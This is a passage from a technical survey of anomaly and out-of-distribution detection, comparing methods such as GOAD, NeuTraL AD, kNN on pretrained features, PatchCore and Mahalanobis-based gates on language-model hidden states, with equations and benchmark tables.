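A rotated photograph is still a plausible photograph, but a row in a table of bank transactions has no equivalent of rotation, and its columns have no natural order. Bergman and Hoshen's method, GOAD, replaces rotations with M random affine transformations. Each multiplies the row x by a random matrix and adds a random vector, giving W_m x + b_m, and the network learns to tell the transformations apart. GOAD also changes the score, because a classifier's probabilities are unreliable on inputs unlike its training data.

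GOAD trains an encoder f so that the copies of normal data made by transformation m cluster around a centre c_m. The probability of a transformation then depends on the distances to the centres:

$$P(m \mid T(x,m)) = \frac{\exp(-\|f(T(x,m)) - c_m\|^2) + \epsilon}{\sum_{m'} \exp(-\|f(T(x,m)) - c_{m'}\|^2) + M\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents overconfident predictions for inputs far from every centre. Suppose there are two centres, and an input lies at squared distances of 100 and 110 from them. Without ε, the nearer centre gets a probability of 0.99995, although the input belongs to neither. With ε, which is much larger than both exponentials, each probability is close to one half. The anomaly score is the sum, over all transformations, of the negative log probability assigned to the correct transformation.

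With the original image transformations, GOAD raised the average on CIFAR-10 from 0.860 to 0.882. Random matrices did not work well on images, because they scramble the neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks rely on. On tabular data, GOAD had F1 scores of 0.984 and 0.989 on two versions of a network-intrusion dataset, but only 0.520 and 0.745 on two medical datasets.

Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images*, let the network learn the transformations too, but it may learn useless ones. If the task is to name the transformation, the first transformation can always output "1" and the second "2". If the task is to match two views of an input, the transformations can leave the input unchanged. In either case the network solves the task perfectly on every input, normal or anomalous, which is an extreme form of the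 problem with pretrained rotation detectors.

Their method, NeuTraL AD, uses K small networks that turn x into x₁ to x_K. Each transformed version must stay similar to the original and differ from the other versions:

$$S(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left(1 + \frac{\sum_{l \ne k} h(x_k, x_l)}{h(x_k, x)}\right)$$

Here h is the exponential of the cosine similarity between two sets of features, with the similarity first divided by a constant, as in the contrastive loss. If every transformation leaves x unchanged, all the values of h are equal and S is K log K for every input. Qiu and colleagues prove that neither of the useless solutions minimises this loss, so training can lower the loss by moving away from them. The same formula gives the anomaly score. Unlike CSI's loss, it compares x only with transformed versions of x, so it can score a new input without other examples.

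NeuTraL AD raised the best AUROC on recordings of epilepsy patients from 0.826 to 0.926. The gain was smaller on a table of heart measurements, where F1 rose by 2.9 points to 60.3 out of 100. Qiu and colleagues expected no benefit for images, for which engineers already have good transformations.

### Raw columns against learned features

A simple baseline casts doubt on whether these tasks help with tabular data. In *Anomaly Detection Requires Better Representations*, Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested GOAD and ICL, a contrastive method that separates a few neighbouring columns from a row and learns to match them with the rest. They evaluated each method with its own anomaly score, then with k-nearest neighbours (kNN) on its learned features. They also ran kNN on the original columns, without a network. The table gives average AUROC.

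| Features | Method's own score | kNN score |
|---|---|---|
| GOAD | 0.782 | 0.876 |
| ICL | 0.889 | 0.894 |
| Original columns | – | 0.902 |

The GOAD row is the clearest evidence that good features do not guarantee a useful score. Both columns use the same trained network, and replacing the score adds more than nine points. But neither network does better than kNN on the raw data. Bergman and Hoshen's results table for GOAD omits that baseline, so readers could not have seen this there.

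Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, repeated the comparison on 26 datasets, with more tasks and the same network designs throughout. They trained networks to name rotations, column shuffles and masks, to restore corrupted rows, and to match altered versions of the same row. For each task, they reported the network design and loss that gave the best detection results, which favours the learned features. Even so, none of the tasks gave better results than kNN on the original columns.

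Rotation training made attacks harder for kNN to detect in one of their datasets, which contains about 567,000 network connections, 2,211 of them attacks. Each connection is described by three numbers. The attacks are easy to find in these raw numbers, where detectors had a median AUROC of 0.997. After rotation training turned the three numbers into a much longer feature vector, kNN's AUROC fell to 0.718. The features still distinguished attacks from normal connections, since a simple classifier trained on labelled attacks separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99.

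Mai and colleagues conclude that the networks add irrelevant directions, which outweigh the useful ones in the distances kNN computes. Suppose an attack differs from normal connections by 3 units in one column, which adds 9 to the squared distance. If the data also has 100 irrelevant columns that vary independently with a variance of 1, they add about 200 to the squared distance between any two rows, with a standard deviation of about 28. The attack's 9 is then hard to distinguish from random variation.

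Mai and colleagues recovered much of the loss in detection performance by discarding the 10% of directions in which the normal features varied most. Discarding more made little further difference. Other detectors, which don't add up distances over all directions, were also less affected on the network-connection data.

Self-supervised tasks did help with some artificial anomalies. Contrastive training beat using the raw columns when the anomalies were small departures from a local cluster or formed clusters of their own. It did not help with anomalies scattered widely across the space, where ordinary distances already work well. Real datasets mix these types, usually in proportions the user doesn't know.

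Neither comparison included NeuTraL AD or time series, so neither contradicts NeuTraL AD's result on the epilepsy recordings. Newer networks are not clearly better on tabular data either, since the top methods in Diop and Plantevit's 2026 comparison were statistically tied.

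## Distances in the feature space of pretrained models

For tabular data, kNN distances between raw rows detected anomalies at least as well as distances between learned features. In photographs of a screw, however, pixel distances mostly measure where the screw lies, because moving it slightly changes thousands of pixels while a small crack changes only a few. A network that has learned to recognise objects gives the screw similar features in both positions, so engineers can measure distances between those features instead.

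The method has two stages:

1. The engineer passes the normal images through a frozen encoder φ, which someone else trained on other data, and stores their features or a summary of them.
2. The detector passes each new image through the same encoder. The anomaly score is the distance between the new features and the stored ones.

Neither stage changes the encoder's weights, so adding a new product takes only a set of photographs of sound examples.

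### Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis distance

Let z = φ(x) be the features of a new input, and let z₁ to z_N be the features of the normal data. The kNN score is the average squared distance from z to its k closest stored vectors, the set N_k(z):

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{z_i \in N_k(z)} \|z - z_i\|^2$$

This score assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data, but the detector has to keep all the stored vectors and search through them for each new input. The Mahalanobis distance needs only their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. In the version that Barkley and colleagues use, which needs no class labels, the score is

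$$s_{\text{M}}(x) = (z-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^T + \lambda I$$

The small constant λ, here 0.0001, keeps the matrix invertible when the features hardly vary in some direction.

Suppose the features have two dimensions, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 9 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 3²/9 = 1 and 3²/0.25 = 36. Normal data often lie 3 units away in the wide direction, which is one standard deviation, but almost never in the narrow direction, where 3 units is six standard deviations. With enough stored points, kNN also gives (0, 3) a higher anomaly score, because (3, 0) has close neighbours and (0, 3) doesn't.

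The two scores can disagree when the normal data form separate clusters. Suppose half the normal images show cats, with features centered at (−5, 0), and half show ships, with features centered at (5, 0), and each class has a variance of 0.25 along both axes. The overall mean is then (0, 0), and the overall variance along the first axis is 25.25. An OOD image at (0, 0) gets a Mahalanobis score of 0, while a typical cat at (−5, 0) gets 25/25.25, or about 0.99, so the detector rates the OOD image as more normal than the cat.

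Class labels solve this problem. The detector computes a mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ_class from the variation within classes, then measures the distance to the closest class mean:

$$s_{\text{class}}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^T\,\Sigma_{\text{class}}^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

The OOD image now scores 25/0.25 = 100 and the typical cat scores 0. The kNN score, which needs no labels, would also flag the OOD image because no stored point lies near it.

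*Set Features for Fine-grained Anomaly Detection* (Cohen, Tzachor and Hoshen, 2023) combines the two distances. It first whitens the features, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then applies kNN. In the paper's tests, this worked slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance to the mean.

### From ImageNet classifiers to DINO

In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) applied kNN to the features of an ImageNet-trained ResNet, a standard image classifier. They compared it with an improved version of Golan and El-Yaniv's rotation method, which learns only from the normal images. The table gives average AUROC with one class as normal and the others as anomalies.

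| Dataset | Rotation method | kNN on ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.901 | 0.925 |
| Flower species | 0.659 | 0.939 |
| Bird species | 0.644 | 0.952 |
| Aerial photographs | 0.832 | 0.922 |
| Microscope images of blood cells | 0.605 | 0.829 |

The largest gains are on flowers and birds, which have only about 10 and 30 training images per class. That is too few to train a good encoder, but kNN can use them without further training. These two results also overstate how well the pretrained features transfer, because ImageNet includes many labelled photographs of birds and other natural objects, so the encoder had already learned from images similar to the "anomalies". Aerial and microscope images are a fairer test. Even there, part of the gap arises because the rival method is weak on images with no natural upright position.

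The method also tolerates some anomalies in the training set. To filter out possible anomalies, Bergman and colleagues compute each training image's kNN distance to the others and discard the half with the largest distances. Discarding half the images still leaves enough data because kNN needs few examples, though it presumably also removes rare normal images. Detection is harder when the normal data contain several classes. With several CIFAR-10 classes mixed in the normal data, AUROC was only 0.717, compared with 0.617 for Golan and El-Yaniv's original method.

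ImageNet features are not tailored to any particular set of normal images. *PANDA* (Reiss, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) adapts them by training the encoder further with the Deep SVDD loss, which pulls the features of normal images towards a fixed centre c. Training for too long causes the collapse that Deep SVDD was designed to avoid. Deep SVDD tries to prevent this by leaving out the bias terms, but that doesn't suit a pretrained ImageNet network, which already has them.

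Reiss and colleagues tried three other safeguards:

- **Early stopping.** Training ends after a fixed number of passes through the data, for example 15 on CIFAR-10.
- **Stopping separately for each image.** The engineer saves a copy of the network every five passes. Each copy scores a new image by its squared distance from c, divided by the average for the training images, and the largest of these ratios becomes the anomaly score.
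- **Elastic weight consolidation.** The loss includes a penalty for changing weights that matter to the original ImageNet task.

For the second safeguard, suppose an anomaly's squared distance is 15 when the training average is 10, then 8 when the average is 2, then 0.012 when the average is 0.01. Dividing each distance by its average gives ratios of 1.5, 4 and 1.2. The method uses 4, the ratio from the copy that best separated this image from the normal data before the collapse.

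The penalty in the third safeguard is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{x}\|\phi(x)-c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where θᵢ* is the original value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, and λ is now a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the average squared derivative of the ImageNet loss with respect to that weight. A weight with a large Fᵢ strongly affects ImageNet classification, so changing it is expensive.

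On CIFAR-10, both the penalty and early stopping raised the AUROC from 0.925 to 0.962. On photographs of cats and dogs, early stopping lowered it from 0.960 to 0.919, while the penalty raised it to 0.973. A user with only normal images could easily miss this drop in AUROC, because the training loss keeps falling as the features collapse.

Reiss and colleagues also tested how much Deep SVDD's own training contributes. They whitened the features of the autoencoder that Deep SVDD starts from, instead of adapting them. This gave an AUROC of 0.646 on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 0.648 they list for the full method. Simply rescaling generic features therefore provided most of the benefit of training with an objective designed for anomaly detection.

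By 2022, better encoders had improved anomaly detection as much as better adaptation had. The table shows average AUROC on the one-class CIFAR-10 test, from a comparison that Reiss and colleagues published that year.

| Encoder | Training on the normal images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None borrowed | Rotation prediction | 0.901 |
| None borrowed | CSI | 0.943 |
| ImageNet classifier | None | 0.925 |
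| ImageNet classifier | PANDA | 0.962 |
| ImageNet classifier | Mean-shifted contrastive loss | 0.972 |
| DINO | None | 0.971 |
| DINO | DINO's own task | 0.984 |

DINO is a self-supervised encoder that learns to give matching outputs for different views of the same photograph. Its frozen features did as well as the best adaptation of the older ImageNet classifier, even though it was trained without labels. Further training on the normal images cut the error nearly in half, from 0.029 to 0.016. Reiss and Hoshen report a similar best score for their mean-shifted loss, 0.986, which is an error of 0.014.

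These averages come from small photographs that each show one large object. Reiss and colleagues also tested photographs of everyday scenes, with vehicles as the normal data and bicycles as the anomalies. DINO's AUROC was 0.734 when they cropped each image to the object and 0.615 when they used the whole scene. PANDA's AUROC was slightly higher on the crops, at 0.770, but no higher on the whole scenes.

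### Why masked autoencoders do worse

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. After further training with labels, it does very well on standard vision tests, so one might expect its features to be good for anomaly detection too. With kNN, however, Reiss and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

| Dataset | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.781 | 0.971 |
| Bird species | 0.731 | 0.939 |
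| A subset of ImageNet | 0.832 | 0.993 |

In a comparison of individual images' nearest neighbours, the MAE neighbours mostly shared the image's colours, while the DINO neighbours showed the same kind of object. The researchers trace this to the training tasks. Filling in a missing patch of grass requires the exact shade of green and the surrounding texture, but it may not matter whether a horse or a dog is standing on the grass. DINO has to match views that differ in colour and framing, so its features keep what the views share, which is mostly the object.

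The MAE features may still contain the information that separates a horse from a dog. A classifier trained with labels can find the relevant directions and ignore the rest, and further training can reshape the features around them. Distances count every direction, including those that record the shade of the grass. Mai and colleagues found the same problem in tabular data. In Reiss and colleagues' tests, training on the normal images improved both encoders, but a large gap remained. Using the MAE's reconstruction error as the score instead of distance also worked badly.

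### Locating defects with patches

A detector that uses a single feature vector for each image can miss a small defect. kNN on ImageNet features of this kind reached an AUROC of only 0.865 on the MVTec inspection images. But the middle layers of an image encoder contain a grid of feature vectors, each describing one patch of the image, and a detector can score these separately.

The *PANDA* paper includes an early version, SPADE, which combines features from three depths of a ResNet into one vector for each pixel. It scores each pixel by its kNN distance to the pixels of normal images. Its AUROC for telling defective pixels from normal ones was 0.962, compared with 0.89 for the best earlier method. Replacing the stored vectors with 50 cluster centres raised the search speed from 2.7 to 41 images a second and lowered the AUROC by only about half a point.

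PaDiM fits a separate mean and covariance matrix at each position in the image and scores each patch by its Mahalanobis distance. This suits parts that always lie in the same place but is less suitable for the MVTec screws. They lie at many angles, so the same position may show a thread in one photograph and the background in another.

Roth, Pemula and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection*, compare each patch with normal patches from any position. Their method, PatchCore, works as follows:

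1. It takes patch features from two middle layers of an ImageNet network and averages each with its neighbours, so that each vector also reflects its surroundings.
2. It collects the vectors from all the normal photographs in a memory bank.
3. It reduces the bank to a small representative subset, called a coreset.
4. For a new photograph, it measures the distance from each patch to the closest one in the bank. The largest distance determines the image's anomaly score, and the grid of distances shows where the defect is.

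Roth and colleagues use middle layers because the last layers lose information about location and are specialised for ImageNet's classes, which have little to do with defects such as scratches. The researchers also raise the anomaly score when the closest stored patch is itself rare.

The full memory bank is large. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) counts 784 patches per photograph in its version of PatchCore, so the 320 sound screws in the MVTec training set would produce about 250,000 vectors. PatchCore looks for the subset C of the full bank B that minimises

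$$\max_{m \in B}\;\min_{n \in C}\;\|m-n\|$$

so that no patch in the full bank lies far from the subset. An exact solution would take too long, so it repeatedly adds the patch that is farthest from everything it has chosen so far. Keeping 1% leaves about 2,500 vectors. A random 1% would consist mostly of background and could miss a rare but normal part, such as the tip of the screw, which would then cause false alarms. The same rule makes contamination more dangerous, though. An unnoticed defect in the training photographs lies far from the other patches, so it is likely to stay in the bank and make similar defects look normal.

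PatchCore's AUROC for whole images on the original MVTec dataset was as high as 0.996, but a detector that scores patches one at a time can miss anomalies made up of normal parts. Cohen and colleagues describe a bag that should hold two screws, two nuts and two washers. If a third nut replaces a washer, every patch still looks normal. On MVTec LOCO, a dataset of such "logical" anomalies, PatchCore's AUROC was 0.690. Cohen and colleagues' method, SINBAD, describes each image by the distribution of its patch features. It projects the features onto random directions, makes a histogram for each direction, and compares the histograms with those of normal images. The histograms record roughly how many parts of each kind there are, but not where they are. SINBAD's AUROC on the same dataset was 0.889.

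### Harder inspection tests

The MVTec AD 2 dataset is much harder for PatchCore, with changing light, transparent objects and tiny defects. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) compares pixel-level F1 scores on the dataset's private test images, whose labels are not public. An F1 of 1 means the detector marked exactly the defective pixels.

| Method | Training lighting | Mixed lighting |
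|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| SuperAD: DINOv2 patches | 0.478 | 0.432 |
| ISVL: reconstruction, trained on the normal images | 0.538 | 0.514 |
| SuperADD: DINOv3 patches | 0.574 | 0.544 |

SuperADD works like PatchCore, with features from four layers of DINOv3, a later and much larger encoder in the DINO family. Roming and colleagues randomly brighten or darken the normal photographs by up to 20% before storing their features, so that the memory bank covers some changes in lighting. They set aside an eighth of the normal photographs to choose the threshold. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the distances in those photographs, multiplied by a constant between 1.3 and 1.5. A factory could set it without seeing a defect, although Roming and colleagues could check their design on public test images with labelled defects.

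The results show that frozen features can compete with a network trained for the task, even under unfamiliar lighting. However, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder, because SuperADD also processes images in overlapping sections and fills gaps in the marked regions. F1, unlike AUROC, also depends on the threshold, so PatchCore's score of 0.037 could reflect a poor threshold as well as poor features.

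SuperADD's results vary greatly between products. Under the training lighting, F1 was 0.885 on fabric but 0.264 on wall plugs and 0.116 on cans. Under mixed lighting, F1 on cans fell to 0.004. The method often missed thin scratches on metal, a single hair in fruit jelly, pieces broken off wall plugs, and empty vials that should have been full. It did find very small defects in rice and walnuts, so small size alone doesn't explain the misses. When a vial is empty or a piece is missing, each remaining patch of the image may look normal on its own, much like the extra nut in the bag.

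Newer or larger encoders do not always help in inspection:

- *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review with its own tests, found that PatchCore still had the best image AUROC on the original MVTec data. A large DINOv2 encoder was best on VisA, another inspection dataset, but larger encoders did not steadily improve the location of defects.
- *MATCH* (2026) tried a small DINOv3 encoder and kept an older ResNet variant, which gave similar or better scores with less computation.
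- In *ADPretrain* (2025), PatchCore with DINOv2 features had an AUROC of 0.955 on MVTec and 0.828 on VisA. Pretraining the features specifically for industrial anomalies raised these to 0.990 and 0.929.

The last result suggests that DINOv2's features contain much of the information needed, but plain distances don't fully use it. Frozen features have practical advantages too. *AnomalyDINO* (2024) matches DINOv2 patches using only a few normal photographs. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses the smallest DINOv3 encoder, with 21 million weights, for inspection on small devices. Because the encoder's weights never change, learning a new product can't make it forget an earlier one.

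### The case for fine-tuning

Researchers once had good reason to think that frozen features were not enough for near-OOD detection. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started with vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) already trained to classify ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. They fine-tuned all the weights to classify CIFAR-100, then used the Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean to detect CIFAR-10 images.

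The AUROC was 0.962, while the best earlier method reached about 0.85. In a plot of the features before fine-tuning, the classes formed separate clusters, but the Mahalanobis scores did not clearly separate the OOD images. Fine-tuning made each class's cluster tighter and left the OOD images further outside. The pretraining method also mattered. A transformer pretrained without labels, using the original DINO, reached only 0.888 after fine-tuning, while one pretrained with labels reached 0.931, although the two classified CIFAR-100 about equally well.

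Even with an AUROC of 0.962, the detector wrongly rejected 18.7% of the CIFAR-100 images when set to catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. But some errors come from the datasets. The OOD images that the detector scored as most normal included a fox labelled as a cat, and vans that were labelled as automobiles but closely resemble CIFAR-100's buses. One of the authors tried the reverse task by hand, picking out CIFAR-10 images from a mixture of the two datasets, and scored about 0.96, while the fine-tuned network scored 0.985.

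Fine-tuning also matters less when a few known anomalies are available. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the frozen features with 10 labelled examples of each CIFAR-10 class, and it reached 0.957. The same classifier reached 0.995 on fine-tuned features.

### Frozen features as encoders grow

Barkley and colleagues returned to the question in 2026, using only frozen encoders and unlabeled normal data. They tested 59 pairs of encoders and detection tasks, 51 of them with images. They shrank the images from the small datasets to 32 by 32 pixels before enlarging them for the encoder, so that differences in resolution would not reveal which images were anomalous.

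They chose two very different detectors. The global one is the label-free Mahalanobis distance, which describes all the normal features with one mean and one covariance matrix. The local one, ReSCOPED, applies their earlier SCOPED statistic to features instead of pixels:

1. A small diffusion model, with about 8 million weights, learns to remove noise from the features of normal images. This takes about two minutes on one graphics processor.
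2. For each normal image, ReSCOPED uses this model to compute the SCOPED statistic T(z), which depends only on how the density changes close to z.
3. It fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these values.
4. It flags a new image if its T(z) is rare on that curve, whether unusually high or unusually low.

Barkley and colleagues chose ReSCOPED's noise level using house numbers as normal data and celebrity faces as OOD data, then kept it fixed for every task. A wide range of noise levels worked about equally well across the encoders, so the choice probably matters little.

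The table shows how AUROC changed with the size of the DINOv3 encoder. In the last two columns, the normal data are photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain objects from other classes.

| Encoder and detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Mahalanobis | 0.997 | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
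| Small, ReSCOPED | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.617 | 0.612 |
| Base, Mahalanobis | 0.990 | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| Base, ReSCOPED | 0.968 | 0.919 | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Large, Mahalanobis | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |
| Large, ReSCOPED | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.855 | 0.910 |

On all three near-OOD tasks, both detectors improved with each increase in size. House numbers were the exception, with the Mahalanobis AUROC falling from 0.997 to 0.983. That is still high, but it means the detector misordered more than five times as many pairs. Most of the other tasks with small images were too easy to show a trend. With CelebA faces or house numbers as the normal data, AUROC was at least 0.993 for both detectors at every DINOv3 size.

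Newer encoders are better at detecting some kinds of OOD input, but not all. Among encoders of the same "base" size, the Mahalanobis AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.761 with the original DINO to 0.829 with DINOv2 and 0.990 with DINOv3. For CIFAR-100, however, it was higher with DINOv2 (0.952) than with DINOv3 (0.923).

These results weaken the case for fine-tuning but don't refute it. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, ReSCOPED reached 0.943 on the large DINOv3 encoder, compared with 0.962 for Fort and colleagues' fine-tuned network. With the datasets reversed, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.970, compared with 0.985 for the fine-tuned network. Both methods came within 0.02 of fine-tuning while using frozen features and no class labels. But the comparison is between a recent encoder, pretrained on about 1.7 billion images, and fine-tuned networks from 2021.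 Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune DINOv3, so their results don't show how much fine-tuning would improve it.

The gap between the two detectors also shrank as the encoder grew. Averaged over SSB-hard and NINCO, it was 0.093 with the small encoder, 0.037 with the base encoder and 0.005 with the large one. The Mahalanobis distance did better with the small and large encoders, and ReSCOPED did better with the base encoder. A user with only normal data can't tell which detector would do better, so with a small encoder the wrong choice could lower the score by about 0.09. With the large encoder the choice would hardly matter, and the Mahalanobis distance is simpler and takes less compute. Barkley and colleagues saw a similar narrowing as language models grew.

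A single mean and covariance matrix can work on 200 classes because the features have hundreds of dimensions. It failed with the cats and ships because there were only two dimensions, and the OOD image fell exactly between the two clusters. With hundreds of dimensions, there are many directions in which the normal data barely vary, and an OOD image that departs from them in any of these gets a high score. Barkley and colleagues' plots of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 scores fit this account. As the encoder grew, the normal images spread out more, but the OOD images moved even further outwards.

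## Unfamiliar prompts and the hidden states of language models

The frozen-feature recipe needs one extra step for text. An image encoder such as DINO produces one vector for a whole image, but a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word) at every layer. These vectors are the model's hidden states. The simplest way to get a single vector for a prompt is to choose a layer and average. If the prompt has L tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_L, its representation is

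$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

For Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion weights, z has 2,560 numbers. The operator computes z for a collection of reference prompts and scores each new prompt by how far its z is from theirs, as with images. Some detectors use only the hidden state of the last token, which in most current models is the only one computed from the whole prompt.

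### What counts as normal for a model that has read the web

Large language models train on recipes, tax advice, poems and text in languages such as Swahili, so few prompts are unlike anything in their training data. Outsiders can rarely check whether a prompt is unfamiliar, because developers seldom publish that data. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) instead estimates how unfamiliar a statement is by how hard it is for the model to predict. For OLMo, a model with public training data, this difficulty correlates closely with how rarely the statement's word sequences occur in the data.

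Most detectors in this section avoid the problem because the operator's reference set defines what is normal. For a bank's chat assistant, the reference set might be last year's customer questions. A request for a sonnet is then out-of-distribution, even if the model's training data included many sonnets.

Such a detector estimates whether a prompt is unfamiliar, but the bank may care more about whether the prompt is harmful or whether the answer will be wrong. A balance request written in Swahili is unfamiliar but harmless, while a polite request for help getting into someone else's account may look much like ordinary business. The model can also give a wrong answer to a routine question about interest rates.

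### Requests outside the known intents

Barkley and colleagues tested the two label-free detectors they used on images on unfamiliar text as well, in two tasks. In the first, the normal data are short requests to a virtual assistant from CLINC150, sorted into 150 intents such as booking a flight, and the OOD inputs are requests that fit none of them. In the second, the normal data are sentences from SST, a collection of film reviews, and the OOD sentences come from other text collections. The table gives AUROC. BERT is much older and smaller than the Qwen3 models.

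| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

Both detectors did better with larger models on CLINC150. On SST, the Mahalanobis distance did better with BERT than with any Qwen3 model, probably because SST is an easy task. Text from a different collection differs in both topic and style, while an out-of-scope request to an assistant, as in CLINC150, reads like any other request. As with images, the choice of detector mattered less with a larger model. On SST, the gap between the two detectors shrank from 0.175 with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.002 with the largest.

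Fine-tuning BERT on the normal text gave at best 0.821 on CLINC150 and 0.981 on SST. The frozen Qwen3-4B therefore beats fine-tuned BERT on CLINC150, the harder task, but not on SST. The comparison did not include a fine-tuned Qwen3.

Despite its AUROC of 0.903, the detector still raises many false alarms when most requests are ordinary. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.683, which means that nearly a third of its alarms were false, averaged over the possible thresholds.

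### A gate before the answer

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of its answer, so a detector can use the hidden states before the answer begins. Barkley and colleagues propose checking them at this point and refusing the request, or passing it to another system, if the anomaly score is too high. With Qwen3-4B on a consumer graphics card, ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds, and a Mahalanobis gate should be faster.

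In their illustration, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores of normal requests, so about one normal request in a hundred would fail the check. They also compute the score after every token, using the average of the hidden states so far. The score of a normal request is unstable at first and falls below the threshold as more words arrive, while the score of an out-of-scope request stays above it for most of the request.

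The early scores are unreliable for two reasons. Each token makes up half of the average after two tokens but only a thirtieth after thirty, so one odd word shifts the early averages much more. The detector was also trained only on averages over complete requests, and the average for "Can you" differs from those even when the request is routine. A gate that acted on the first few tokens could therefore reject normal customers. Barkley and colleagues show example requests but give no error rate for the gate, so we don't know how often this would happen.

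### Perplexity as a rival signal

A language model also supplies a more obvious measure of surprise. It assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and perplexity summarises how well it predicted a text y of T tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, if there is one. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Perplexity is the text version of the likelihood scores that ranked house numbers above photographs, and it has some of the same problems.

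Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to summarise BBC news articles and then gave it other kinds of text. They compared the perplexity of its summaries with Mahalanobis distances, using average hidden states either of the input or of the summary. They also tried a relative distance,

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)$$

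where MD₀ is the distance from a broad sample of other text. Suppose an oddly worded BBC article and a forum post both lie at a distance of 90 from the BBC articles. If their distances from general web text are 95 and 60, the relative scores are −5 and 30, and only the forum post looks foreign. The table gives AUROC, with BBC articles as the normal data.

| OOD text | Perplexity of summary | Mahalanobis, input | Mahalanobis, summary | Relative, summary |
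|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail news | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| News from 38 publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

The CNN and Daily Mail summaries look slightly more normal than the BBC ones by perplexity. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted". This stock sentence is presumably easy to predict, so it would have low perplexity, but its hidden states may not resemble those of a real summary.

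In translation, the perplexity AUROC ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 over nine test sets. The relative distance of the input had an AUROC of at least 0.798 on eight of them, but only 0.389 on the ninth, legal text. Ren and colleagues point out that the legal texts share many words with the training data, so this set may not differ much from that data.

*AP-OOD* (2026) reports the reverse ranking for Pythia-160M, a small general-purpose language model, using the model's training set, a large mixed collection of text called the Pile, as the normal data. Over five kinds of OOD text, perplexity averages an AUROC of 0.776 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.678. On posts from the message board 4chan, the distance scores 0.353, which is worse than guessing. The distance uses one mean and one covariance matrix, which may describe BBC articles well but not a collection as varied as the Pile. Perplexity measures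 how well Pythia predicts a text, and Pythia was trained to predict the Pile. The paper's method replaces the plain average over tokens with attention pooling, which weights them unequally. It raises the average AUROC to 0.867, though its average FPR@95 is still 56%.

### Whether the answer will be wrong

Ren and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict bad output. People rated 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ. This measure is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they agree as often as they disagree, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The signs in the table are set so that a higher τ means the score predicts quality better.

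| Score | BBC articles only | All four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance, input | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Relative distance, summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of percentile ranks: perplexity and summary distance | 0.250 | 0.415 |

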